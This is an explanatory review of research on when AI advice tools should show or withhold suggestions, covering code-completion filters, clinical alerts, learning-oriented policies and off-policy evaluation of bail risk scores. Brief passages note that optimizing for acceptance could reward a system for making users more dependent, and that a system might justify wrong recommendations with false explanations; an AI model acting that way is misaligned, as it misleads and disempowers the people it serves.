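The code editor Cursor has no separate filter. In 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how the company trains the suggestion model itself to stay silent. In their simplified example, the model receives a reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. The expected reward from showing a suggestion is

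0.75*P* − 0.25(1 − *P*),

which is positive when *P* is above 25%. This is Horvitz's threshold with a benefit three times the cost. An earlier version of Copilot used a separate filter with a cutoff of 15%. If its score was a probability of acceptance, as Jackson and colleagues suspect, that cutoff implies a benefit almost six times the cost.

Cursor uses reinforcement learning, which makes the choices that earned high rewards more likely. The data must come from the current version of the model, so before each training step Cursor releases the new version to users and collects their responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the reduction was in rejected ones. Jackson and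 colleagues don't report whether programmers worked faster or wrote better code.

Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a newer system that also learns when to make no suggestion. Its reward comes mainly from a language model that judges whether a suggestion, or the lack of one, was appropriate. The developers adjusted the judge's instructions using recorded acceptances and rejections, but acceptance is not itself the reward.

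Some of the improvement came from a rule that requires no prediction. When a user ignored a suggestion, the editor sometimes showed it again in another form. In a randomised test, preventing these repeats reduced the number of dismissed suggestions by 22% without significantly changing the number accepted.

### What the predictors learn

A model can predict acceptance well with little information about the quality of a suggestion. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, studied about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company. Their model was right 92% of the time on data with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. Its most important inputs included the version of the programming software and the developer's past acceptance rate. The length of the suggested code and its similarity to the code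 before it did not differ meaningfully between accepted and rejected suggestions.

Knowing what the programmer is doing also helps predict whether they will accept a suggestion. In an earlier study, Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 programmers to label what they had been doing at each moment, such as thinking or checking a suggestion. Adding these labels to a model that predicts acceptance raised its accuracy from 62% to 84%. A working tool doesn't have such labels, so it has to rely on indirect signs such as typing speed.

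A filter that relies on past acceptance can also keep hiding good suggestions, because users can't accept suggestions they don't see. A bandit algorithm that doesn't explore has the same problem. JetBrains has to switch off its existing filters to collect training data for new ones, because the existing filters would otherwise bias the sample.

### Why acceptance is a flawed target

In decision support, acceptance has the same weakness as adherence, which is that it counts advice people didn't need. The table applies the formula from *Beyond AI advice* to two types of yes-or-no case, again assuming that people adopt 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice that contradicts them.

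| Type of case | Person's accuracy alone | AI's accuracy | Final decisions that match the advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 95% | 93% | 0.7 points |
| Hard | 60% | 80% | 69% | 8.5 points |

A filter that shows advice only when the user is at least 80% likely to accept it would show advice on the easy cases and hide it on the hard ones, where it helps far more. It would also count acceptance as a success when the user replaces a correct answer with wrong advice. Favoring easy cases is less of a problem in programming, where an accepted suggestion can save typing even if the programmer already knew what to write.

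Filtering by likely acceptance also favours short suggestions. If each line of a five-line suggestion independently has a 90% chance of being right, the whole suggestion has only a 59% chance. A tool that maximises acceptance would therefore offer one line at a time.

Mozannar and colleagues tested for this bias with 164 programming problems. They cut each correct solution off at every possible point and scored the pieces with an acceptance model. When the model was given the problem description and the first one to three lines of the solution, the highest-scoring piece ended within the first fifth of the solution in more than 60 problems. In at least 40, it was a single token, which is a word or part of one. The bias did not appear when the model was given only the description. The model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot had shown, so some of the bias may come from Copilot itself.

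According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally trained Copilot to maximise its acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many simple, short suggestions. It now also measures how many accepted characters remain in the code. When Microsoft tested its 2026 model without changes to the editor, the number of accepted suggestions did not change significantly, but the number of accepted characters still present after 30 seconds fell by 13%. Code that is kept may still contain errors that nobody has noticed.

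In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured both acceptance and correctness. They gave 55 students in a first-year programming course a tool that occasionally made a deliberately wrong suggestion, such as decreasing a counter that the student needed to increase. Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key also accepted more of the wrong ones (correlation 0.73). They did no better on the programming task (correlation with the number of tests passed −0.10).

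Anyone who accepts more suggestions of every kind will accept more wrong ones, so the first correlation doesn't show that these students were worse at recognising errors. But an acceptance filter would show these students the most suggestions, even though they are the least likely to reject a wrong one. Training for acceptance could also reward a system for making its users more dependent on it.

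### Clinical alerts

The same calculation applies to hospital software that warns a doctor when two drugs may interact. A filter could predict which alerts the doctor would probably override instead of changing the prescription, and hide them.

Suppose doctors act on 100 of every 1,000 alerts. A filter hides 500 of the 1,000, and doctors would have overridden 98% of those 500. The filter halves the number of interruptions, but it also hides 10 of the 100 alerts that doctors would have acted on.

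Whether this is acceptable depends on the threshold. If acting on an alert prevents harm 200 times as bad as reading an unnecessary one, the software should show any alert with more than about a 0.5% chance of changing the prescription. The hidden alerts had an average chance of 2%. Hiding them spares prescribers 490 unnecessary alerts but does as much harm as making them read 2,000.

The filter's training data may also be misleading, because an override doesn't prove that the alert was wrong. A doctor worn down by constant alerts may dismiss a correct one, and the filter would then learn to hide similar alerts. To avoid this, the hospital would need to train the filter on expert reviews of the alerts or on what happened to the patients.

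## Policies that trade accuracy now for human skill later

People learn from the decisions they work through themselves, so help that improves today's answer can slow their learning. The gain rule makes this more likely because it favours showing advice in cases where the person is weak and the AI is strong, which are often the cases where the person has most to learn. A trainee doctor who always sees the answer on difficult X-rays may decide more accurately this week but still be unable to read them alone next year.

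*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which people learned nothing about a task from recommendations with explanations, but did learn when they saw only the explanations and had to draw the conclusion themselves. Outside help can also leave people too confident that they could do similar tasks alone.

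To weigh the two aims against each other, Buçinca and colleagues give the system a reward for each decision:

*r* = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*d*.

Here *p* is 1 if the person's current answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *d* is 1 if they later answer a test question on the same topic correctly without help. The weight λ runs from 0, where only current accuracy counts, to 1, where only later skill counts.

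Suppose a recommendation gives someone a 75% chance of being right now and a 55% chance later, while an explanation alone gives them 68% now and 65% later. The recommendation earns the higher reward when λ is below about 0.41, and the explanation does above that.

The right value of λ depends on how often the person will have to decide alone. At λ = 0.5, one correct answer later is worth as much as one now. If practice on one case improves ten later unaided decisions, λ should be about 0.91.

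### Two policies from one dataset

In the experiments, people recruited online chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. One such person was Daniel, an obese 31-year-old cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible. The two sets were pilates, tai chi and yoga, and running, dancing and rope skipping. An expert in human movement had decided which set was better. The answer to each question depended on one of four factors: the intensity of the exercise, the person's goal, their medical condition or their safety.

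The system could offer four kinds of support:

- No help.
- An explanation only, such as the fact that pilates supports flexibility.
- A recommendation with an explanation.
- A button that reveals the recommendation and explanation on demand.

It chose between them based on the state, which combines five facts: the topic of the question (one of four), whether the person's need for cognition is high or low, whether the AI is right on this question, whether the person has done well on earlier questions about the topic, and whether they did well on three questions at the start. Need for cognition is the enjoyment of effortful thinking, measured here with a four-item questionnaire. There are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states.

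To collect training data, Buçinca and colleagues had 142 people answer 33 questions each. The system assigned the kind of support almost at random on 24 of these, and the other nine were tests without help. Within each block of 12 supported questions, all questions on the same topic came with the same kind of support, so the test question that followed could indicate how much people had learned from that support.

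The system then used Q-learning, a method that estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect from giving support *a* in state *s*. For each recorded decision it makes the update

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)],

where *s*′ is the state at the next question and the maximum is over the kinds of support *a*′ available there. The step size α controls how far each observation moves the estimate, and γ controls how much future rewards count. The finished policy gives the support with the highest *Q* in each state.

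With both λ and γ set to zero, the accuracy policy's formula only averages how often people answered correctly with each kind of support in each state. A contextual bandit estimates the same averages, but here the data already exist, so no exploration is needed during use. The accuracy policy's results are therefore not evidence that planning ahead helps. Only the learning policy, with λ at 1 and γ at 0.99, took later questions into account.

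There was little data for either purpose. The 3,408 supported decisions averaged about 13 per combination of state and support, and about 7 in states where the AI was wrong. The system had only six test answers from each person to estimate learning.

### What each policy chose

When the AI was right, the accuracy policy mostly showed the recommendation with its explanation. When the AI was wrong, it usually gave no help to people with a high need for cognition. People with a low need for cognition got either no help or the button. These options were nearly the same for them, because they pressed the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the other group.

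The learning policy most often gave people with a low need for cognition an explanation alone. It did this much less for people with a high need for cognition, who could apparently learn from a recommendation and explanation together. To test whether the trait explained this difference, Buçinca and colleagues shuffled the need-for-cognition labels 1,000 times and trained new policies each time. The learning policies differed more between the shuffled groups than between the real ones in only 0.2% of the shuffles. For the accuracy policies, this happened in 10% of the shuffles, so the trait may not have mattered for them.

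Whether the AI was right made little difference to the learning policy. The researchers had written the explanations to be true even when the recommendation was wrong. For example, if the AI wrongly recommended running to Daniel, the explanation would be that running makes him exercise as intensely as he can. A real system might defend a wrong recommendation with a false explanation, which could teach people something untrue.

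### The two experiments

In the first experiment, 316 participants each answered 6 questions alone, 21 with support and 6 more alone. In the second, 964 participants each answered 9 questions alone, 15 with support and 9 more alone. The second experiment added a combined policy with λ at 0.5, a policy that chose support at random, and one that always gave only an explanation. The AI was right on 71.4% of the supported questions in the first experiment and 73.3% in the second.

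The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with "high" and "low" referring to need for cognition.

| Experiment and policy | With support, high | With support, low | Later alone, high | Later alone, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Accuracy | 75 | 70 | 61 | 56 |
| 1: Learning | 66 | 68 | 61 | 66 |
| 1: Always recommendation and explanation | 67 | 65 | 63 | 64 |
| 2: Accuracy | 75 | 77 | 63 | 62 |
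| 2: Combined | 72 | 73 | 64 | 62 |
| 2: Learning | 67 | 68 | 60 | 62 |
| 2: Random | 68 | 68 | 65 | 62 |
| 2: Always explanation only | 69 | 70 | 62 | 66 |
| 2: Always recommendation and explanation | 69 | 67 | 63 | 58 |

In both experiments, the accuracy policy led to better decisions with support than always showing a recommendation with an explanation, both for people with a high need for cognition and for people with a low one. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition also achieved complementarity, with 75% accuracy against 71.4% for the AI and 59% for people alone. In the second, only people with a low need for cognition significantly outperformed the AI.

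Skill was much harder to improve. The learning policy led to better later scores than the accuracy policy only among people with a low need for cognition, and only in the first experiment. Even there, people under the learning policy scored 66%, which was not significantly better than the 64% scored by those who had always seen a recommendation with an explanation. The gap between the two policies may therefore be due more to these people learning less under the accuracy policy than to them learning more under the learning policy.

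That would make sense on this task, because the explanations contained the facts people needed to learn. A policy that hid all help when the AI was wrong also hid a true fact about exercise. Withholding help gives people practice, but they learn little from it if they lack the knowledge to work out the answer and nobody tells them whether they got it right.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the second experiment gave people too little to learn from, since it had only five supported questions per topic instead of seven. In an earlier version of the study, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, they also pointed out that the explanations taught facts about exercises but not how to balance a person's goals against their preferences. The median participant in the second experiment finished in about 14 minutes, so the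 experiment measured skill only a few minutes after practice. The Taipei programming course tested lasting skill better, with a final exam after five months, but its system chose the practice problems rather than the help.

In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition who always saw only explanations scored 66% on the later test, against 58% for those who also saw recommendations. This difference was significant when tested by itself, but the overall test across all six policies was not. Puzzlingly, the people who seemed to learn more also answered more questions incorrectly when the AI was wrong (76%, compared with 59%).

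Buçinca and colleagues count these errors as over-reliance, although people would have made some of them without help. They suggest that some people may have thought about a misleading explanation and found it plausible. The explanations also included praise for an exercise from one of the two sets, and participants could have read the praise as a recommendation.

The combined policy was not significantly worse than the accuracy policy on accuracy or the learning policy on learning. But the later scores differed so little between policies that this is weak evidence that the combined policy is a good compromise. In the second experiment, participants with a high need for cognition felt that they had learned more with the accuracy and combined policies than with the learning policy, but their test scores did not differ significantly. A designer who replaced *d* with a survey question about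 perceived learning could therefore end up rewarding the wrong policy.

### A policy that knows when the AI is wrong

The main limitation of these experiments is that the system always had access to whether the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues used this information in place of the AI's uncertainty and acknowledge that doing so is unrealistic. They wanted to test the method without the complication of a poor uncertainty estimate.

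No deployed system has this information. Each question had only two possible answers, so a system that could detect when the AI was wrong could also identify the right answer and show it. The comparison with the AI's 71.4% is therefore unfair to the AI, which had to answer without that information.

Suppose someone is right 59% of the time alone and follows every recommendation they see, and the AI is right 71.4% of the time. If the system hides exactly the wrong recommendations, the person will be right about 88% of the time, 17 percentage points more than if it showed every recommendation. If it hides only 60% of the wrong ones, along with 20% of the correct ones, the person will be right about 76% of the time, and the gain shrinks to about 4 points.

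The study has since appeared in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, said in its announcement that the system considers how confident the AI is. But in the revised manuscript that Buçinca and colleagues prepared for the ACM, this input is still whether the AI is actually right. The revision therefore leaves open whether the accuracy policy would work with a real confidence estimate.

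The system's record of how well the person was doing on each topic would also be hard to keep up to date in practice because the system, like Modiste, needs the right answer soon after each decision.

### Need for cognition and help on request

The experiments can't show whether separate policies for people with a high and a low need for cognition were useful, because every participant who got a trained policy got the one designed for their own group. The accuracy policies were similar for both groups, so a single policy for everyone might have done as well.

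Need for cognition most clearly affected how often people asked for help. If a training programme lets people choose when to see the AI's advice, some will see it far more often than others, even if everyone has equal access to it. People with a low need for cognition would see it less often, and so avoid much of the AI's bad advice, but they would also miss explanations that they could learn from.

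Help that the system controls is hard to compare with help that people request if the two groups receive different amounts. If people request help on a fifth of cases while the system gives it on half, a difference in later skill could come from the amount of help rather than from who controlled it. A fair trial would match the amounts, for instance by having the system help some trainees on as many cases as others had requested, and then test everyone without help.

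When the AI was wrong in the first experiment, participants answered incorrectly on 58% of the questions where they had the button, 63% where they immediately saw the recommendation and explanation, and 72% where they saw only the explanation. These figures are also inconclusive, because the trained policies determined who got which kind of help and when.

Using a personality trait as an input also raises ethical problems. Buçinca and colleagues warn that an employer could use records of workers' skill or motivation to discriminate against them. They argue that workers should decide which traits the system tracks, and that workers, not their managers, should choose its goals.

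### Choosing what a doctor gets to learn

Fifteen-minute experiments can't show much about how to balance accuracy and skill over a career. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) study the question mathematically in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*. In their main example, a doctor estimates the risk of an infection for one patient after another. An algorithm chooses which tests to run, and the doctor interprets the results.

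The true risk is a weighted sum of the test results,

*y* = *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *aₙxₙ*,

where each result *xᵢ* has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the results are independent of one another. The algorithm knows the true weights *aᵢ*, but the doctor uses weights *hᵢ* that may be wrong. If a test isn't run, the doctor assumes an average result. That test then adds *aᵢ*² to the expected squared error of the estimate. If the test is run, it adds (*aᵢ* − *hᵢ*)². Running it therefore improves today's estimate only if the doctor's weight has the right sign and is less than twice the true weight.

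Noti and colleagues give an example with three tests:

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if not run | Error if run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

For a single patient, the algorithm should choose tests 2 and 3, which give a total error of 0.0925. Running all three gives 0.2525, which is worse than the 0.14 from running none. Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor reads far too much into it.

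The best choice of tests can change if the doctor will see more patients. Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight by using it once. If the algorithm always runs all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for everyone after that. If it always runs only tests 2 and 3, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one, because the doctor never learns how to read test 1. Running only two tests therefore produces less total error than running all three over two patients (0.1825 versus 0.2525), but more over three (0.2725 versus 0.2525).

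The algorithm's patience is a number δ between 0 and 1. An error *t* patients from now counts δ*ᵗ* times as much as one today. δ can also stand for the chance that there will be another patient. In this example, the algorithm should include test 1 if δ is above 0.64, which corresponds to an expected total of about three patients or more. If each use of a test corrects only a tenth of the error in the weight the doctor gives it, the threshold rises to about 0.90, or about ten patients.

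Noti and colleagues prove in general that the best choice shifts towards more informative tests as the algorithm becomes more patient or the doctor learns faster. Weather apps are an everyday example of the impatient choice. Many show humidity, which people know how to interpret, although the dew point is a better measure of how uncomfortable the air will feel.

They also prove that some fixed set of tests, used from the first patient onwards, is always at least as good as any changing sequence, so the algorithm never needs to change its choice. This is because a test becomes more useful each time the doctor uses it. A set that is worth using again today will be even more useful tomorrow, so there is no reason to switch later, and if a new set will be worth learning eventually, the doctor benefits sooner by starting now.

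In this model, skill matters only because it improves later decisions that the algorithm still supports. Buçinca and colleagues instead reward their algorithm for how well people do without help. The two aims can conflict. If the budget allows three tests per patient and ten exist, even an algorithm that gives heavy weight to future decisions may not teach the doctor about the other seven. That would matter if the doctor moved to a hospital that used different tests.

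### When one test hints at another

*Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) drops the assumption that test results are independent. In its model, the doctor estimates missing test results from those of the tests that were run. To use those estimates well, the doctor must also know how much the missing tests matter, and can learn this only by seeing their results.

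Suppose there are two tests, each with a true weight of 1, and the budget allows only one per patient. The results have a correlation of 0.8, so after a result of *x* on one test, the doctor's best guess for the other is 0.8*x*. At first the doctor gives both tests a weight of zero, and again learns a test's true weight after using it once. The expected squared errors are:

| Policy | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Each later patient |
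|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 every time | 3.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Test 1, then test 2, then either one | 3.60 | 1.36 | 0.36 |

Switching to test 2 raises the error for the second patient by 0.36 and lowers it by 0.64 for every later patient. By then the doctor knows what both tests mean and can use either one to account for the other. An error of 0.36 remains because one test predicts the other only imperfectly.

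If the tests were uncorrelated, switching would raise the second patient's error from 1 to 2 and bring no later benefit. The doctor would know the weight of the missing test but have no way to guess its result.

When the two tests matter equally and the doctor starts by ignoring both, Guan and colleagues find that the algorithm should alternate between them if the correlation is above

√[(1 − δ) / (1 − δ/α²)],

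where each use of a test divides the doctor's error in its weight by α. For a patient algorithm with δ at 0.99 and a slow learner with α at 1.05, the threshold is about 0.31.

With more tests and unequal weights, the best policy explores by varying the tests for a while, then commits to a single set unless two or more sets are exactly tied. This exploration lets the person learn about the tests. The algorithm already has all the information it needs, unlike bandit algorithms such as Modiste, which explore to learn about the person.

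Guan and colleagues prove that a fixed set of tests can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy as δ approaches 1, whenever any of the tests are correlated. The proof relies on an extreme case, in which the doctor is badly wrong about one test but would correct the mistake after seeing it once. The losses were smaller in their simulations. With a budget of one test out of two, the best fixed choice had a total error about 8% higher than the best policy's at a correlation of 0.5, and nearly twice as high at 0.99.

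Exploration also varied widely in length. In one simulated case, it lasted 49 patients at a correlation of 0.6 and more than 150 at 0.99. When the budget allowed two tests out of three, it averaged fewer than 24 patients at every simulated correlation, because the doctor learned about more tests from each patient.

Finding the best sequence is computationally intractable when there are many tests. But in small simulations, planning for only the first 120 of 600 patients and then repeating the last choice achieved at least 99% of the best possible performance.

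Both models assume that the algorithm knows what the doctor believes and how quickly the doctor learns. Guan and colleagues found that misjudging the doctor's learning speed by half reduced performance by only 1.5%. A similar error about how the doctor guesses missing results reduced it by 19%.

The more doubtful assumption is that people's beliefs always move towards the truth as they use a test. People again need feedback for this to happen, and even with it, they may learn slowly or draw the wrong lesson. Noti and Chen's pretrial experiment produced only weak evidence of learning.

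## Estimating a policy's effect from logged decisions

Before trying a new advising policy on people, a designer can use decisions logged under an old policy to estimate how well the new one would work. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. Each record contains the case, whether the person saw advice, what they decided and, ideally, the right answer. It never contains what the person would have decided if the system had made the opposite choice about showing advice. If the new policy would have withheld advice that the old one showed, the designer has to infer the result from other cases.

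### Assumptions about the log

Giacchetta and colleagues set out the assumptions that make this inference possible. Four of them can easily fail in practice:

- Showing advice was as good as random, given the recorded facts about the case. This fails if doctors call up the AI's advice when something about a patient worries them and nobody records what it was.
- Both options occurred for every kind of case. This fails if a hospital's software always shows advice for patients over 80, because the log then contains no unaided decisions about them.
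- Advice on one case did not affect decisions on other cases. This fails if a judge who sees several high risk scores in the morning is stricter all afternoon.
- Decision-makers are interchangeable, so the people who decided with advice resemble those who decided without it and those who will use the new policy. This fails if junior doctors adopt a tool first and senior doctors ignore it.

In the email data that Giacchetta and colleagues used, participants were randomly assigned to see advice or not. The photograph data are weaker evidence of advice's effect because the decisions without advice come from one study and those with advice from another. Any difference in skill between the two groups of participants would look like an effect of advice. Giacchetta and colleagues consider the groups comparable because both studies used the same images and recruited similar people.

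### Two estimators

Suppose an old system showed advice at random half the time, and its log contains eight decisions. The last column gives a model's predicted probability that the person would decide correctly under the new policy.

| Case | Old system | New policy | Decision | Predicted chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Showed | Show | Right | 0.9 |
| 2 | Showed | Show | Right | 0.8 |
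| 3 | Withheld | Withhold | Right | 0.8 |
| 4 | Withheld | Withhold | Wrong | 0.6 |
| 5 | Showed | Withhold | Right | 0.7 |
| 6 | Showed | Withhold | Wrong | 0.6 |
| 7 | Withheld | Show | Wrong | 0.7 |
| 8 | Withheld | Show | Right | 0.5 |

The new policy matches the log on the first four cases, and three of those decisions were right. Each case had a 50% chance of a match, so each matching case counts as two. The new policy's estimated accuracy is (3 / 0.5) / 8 = 75%.

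This is the inverse-propensity estimator. In general, it is

(1/*n*) Σ *mᵢcᵢ* / *pᵢ*,

where *mᵢ* is 1 if the old system did what the new policy would do and 0 otherwise, and *cᵢ* is 1 if the decision was right and 0 otherwise. The propensity *pᵢ* is the probability that the old system would do what the new policy would do in that case.

The estimator needs no model of how people decide, but it can be very noisy. If the old system had only a 10% chance of making the new policy's choice, a matching case counts ten times, so a few unusual cases can dominate the result. The estimate can also exceed 100%. It would have been 125% if five of the eight cases had matched and all five decisions had been right. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by *n* keeps the estimate from exceeding 100%.

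The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the matching cases to correct them:

(1/*n*) Σ [*qᵢ* + *mᵢ*(*cᵢ* − *qᵢ*) / *pᵢ*],

where *qᵢ* is the predicted chance of a right decision under the new policy. In the example, the predictions average 70%. The four matching decisions were slightly worse than predicted, which lowers the estimate to 67.5%. This is below the inverse-propensity estimate because the matching cases happened to be ones that the model considered easy.

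With enough data, this estimator gives the right answer if either the predictions or the propensities are correct, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust. In a randomised trial the propensities are known, so poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

Even then, small gains are hard to detect. With 1,000 decisions, advice shown at random half the time and a true accuracy of 75%, the inverse-propensity estimate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. A doubly robust estimate that predicts 75% for every case reduces this to about 4 points. Many gains in the experiments described so far were smaller than that.

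### When nobody sees the right answer

Both estimators require the log to record whether each decision was right. In many settings, the decision determines whether anyone finds out, which researchers call the selective labels problem. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes facing this problem while consulting for a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer had approved an applicant whom the AI would have rejected, the company could use repayment records to see who was right. It had no such records for applicants the officer had rejected but the AI would have approved, because they never received loans. The company could check whether a stricter system would avoid losses, but not whether a more generous one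 would find good borrowers.

A randomised trial solves part of the problem. If chance determines whether a judge sees a risk score, the share of defendants who would stay out of trouble if released should be about the same in the groups with and without the score. If a larger share of the group with the score is released and stays out of trouble, the judge must have treated a correspondingly smaller share too harshly. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in harsh mistakes between the groups, even though they cannot count those mistakes in either group.

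### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues developed this argument for the trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only for even-numbered cases. The analysis covers only each person's first arrest in the study, to limit the chance that a score from one hearing would influence another.

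The table uses counts from Imai and colleagues' preliminary data, with a new crime as the outcome.

| | PSA not shown (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

When the judge saw the PSA, the share of people who got a signature bond and then committed a crime was 1.1 percentage points lower. The share who got a signature bond and committed no crime was 0.7 points higher, so unnecessary cash bail must have been 0.7 points less common. The total error rate was therefore about 1.7 points lower (calculated before rounding), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points fewer errors to almost 6 points more.

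Ben-Michael and colleagues used updated outcomes and a doubly robust estimator, and also found no significant effect on the judge's accuracy. A simple comparison of this size can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Their data come from one judge and about 40% of the cases in the full trial.

The PSA never made decisions alone in the trial, so its accuracy is harder to compare with the judge's. Without the printout, the judge gave a signature bond in 195 cases where the PSA recommended cash bail, and the records show what happened after release. In another 89 cases, the judge set cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond. The judge was right about anyone in this group who would have committed a crime on a signature bond, and the PSA was right about the rest. The number who would have done so could be anywhere from 0 to 89, so these cases alone leave a range of about 19 percentage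 points for the difference in error rates. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by combining information from both halves of the trial.

Even with this uncertainty, the PSA alone would have caused significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. Its overall error rate for new crimes was significantly higher than the judge's only among non-white defendants. Across all defendants, the judge did significantly better only if unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime by someone released. For violent crime, this minimum ratio is 0.35 in the 2024 preprint. Only about 5% of defendants were recorded as committing a violent crime, so nearly all cash bail is unnecessary by this measure. The PSA did not do significantly better than the judge at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

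The same method can evaluate an algorithm that was not used in the trial, as long as the algorithm can produce a recommendation for each old case. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an older open language model, and found that following its recommendations would also have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did.

In all of these comparisons, whether a decision is right depends on what the person would do if released on a signature bond. Setting cash bail for someone who would commit a crime under either decision therefore counts as correct, even though it doesn't prevent the crime. Imai and colleagues separate such people from those whose crimes a stricter decision would prevent, but this requires stronger assumptions.

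### When to show the score

To find when the judge should see the PSA, Ben-Michael and colleagues considered only rules that move in one direction as the risk scores rise, such as showing the PSA above some level of risk. The policy they found is limited to the cases with a violence flag, about 300 of the 1,891.

The estimated 0.01 reduction in the error rate amounts to about 19 fewer mistakes in the whole dataset. Even this is probably too favourable, because Ben-Michael and colleagues picked the rule that looked best on these same cases, so some of its apparent advantage may be luck.

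Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases where the judge should follow the PSA. They required the PSA to do better even under the least favourable assumption about the missing outcomes. The resulting rule is similar to the one for showing the PSA and reduces the worst-case error rate by only 0.004.

### Rules the old system never tried

The trial randomised whether the judge saw the PSA, but not what it recommended. For example, the PSA flags a person for violence if they have at least four points, based on factors such as a violent current offence or earlier convictions. Nobody with three points received the flag, so the log can't directly show what would happen if the threshold were three, and the inverse-propensity estimator would divide by zero.

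*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) assumes that results change gradually between similar cases. For each possible rule, the method finds the worst result consistent with the log and this assumption, then chooses the rule whose worst result is best. If no change is certain to help, it keeps the existing rule.

Suppose a system shows advice only for cases with a risk score of 4 or more, and people correctly decide 85% of cases with a score of 4. Assume also that accuracy with advice changes by at most 5 percentage points for each step in the score.

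| Score | Accuracy without advice | Lowest possible accuracy with advice | Safe choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 80% | Start showing advice |
| 2 | 74% | 75% | Start showing advice |
| 1 | 78% | 70% | Keep withholding it |

Advice might also help when the score is 1, but the data aren't enough to be sure. In a simulated example, Ben-Michael and colleagues' safe rule improved results by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for the best possible rule.

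The guarantee depends on the limit the designer assumes. If accuracy could change by 10 points per step, the safe rule would start showing advice only at a score of 3. The log can't show which limit is right, because it contains no decisions with advice below a score of 4. In the simulated example, Ben-Michael and colleagues used the true limits, which a designer would not know.

The method's result for the PSA depended on the weight given to a new violent crime relative to the harm of flagging someone. The safe rule flagged fewer people than the existing rule when that weight was low enough, but the method kept the existing rule when the weight was high. The data were too noisy to justify any change to the recommendation between a signature bond and cash bail.

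### Hidden reasons for showing advice

Many logs come from systems where people ask for advice when they want it. If their reasons don't appear in the log, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a hospital sees equal numbers of easy and hard cases, but doesn't record which are which:

| Type of case | Share where the doctor asks for advice | Accuracy without advice | Accuracy with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
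| Easy | 20% | 90% | 95% |
| Hard | 80% | 50% | 60% |

Advice helps doctors with both easy and hard cases. Yet in the log, they decided correctly in 67% of cases with advice and 82% without, because they mostly ask for it on hard cases. A policy trained on this log would learn to withhold advice that helps. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. To remove it, the hospital would have to record the difficulty of each case or randomise some of the advice.

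Randomising whether the judge sees the PSA prevents bias only in the comparison between showing and withholding it. The Dane County judge also had a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job or family. None of this is in the data. The missing information doesn't bias that comparison, because the judge had such information in both groups. It would bias an attempt to guess what people with cash bail would have done from the behaviour of similar-looking people with signature bonds, since something in the police account may have led the judge to set cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate a range for the PSA's accuracy instead of filling in the missing outcomes.

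A sensitivity analysis can test how much a possible hidden influence would change the result. Imai and colleagues provide one for the parts of their analysis that randomisation doesn't protect from such influences.

### When people adapt to the new policy

Off-policy estimates assume that people respond to a piece of advice the same way whichever policy shows it. In the Dane County trial, whether the judge received a printout depended only on the case number, so it revealed nothing about the defendant. Under the learned policy, the judge would soon learn to treat a printout as a warning and its absence as reassurance. The estimated gain doesn't account for either reaction.

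Live tests suggest that such reactions matter. Participants in Giacchetta and colleagues' study followed advice on emails less often when the policy chose to show it than when they had requested it. Programmers also seem to have changed how they worked in response to the JetBrains trigger.

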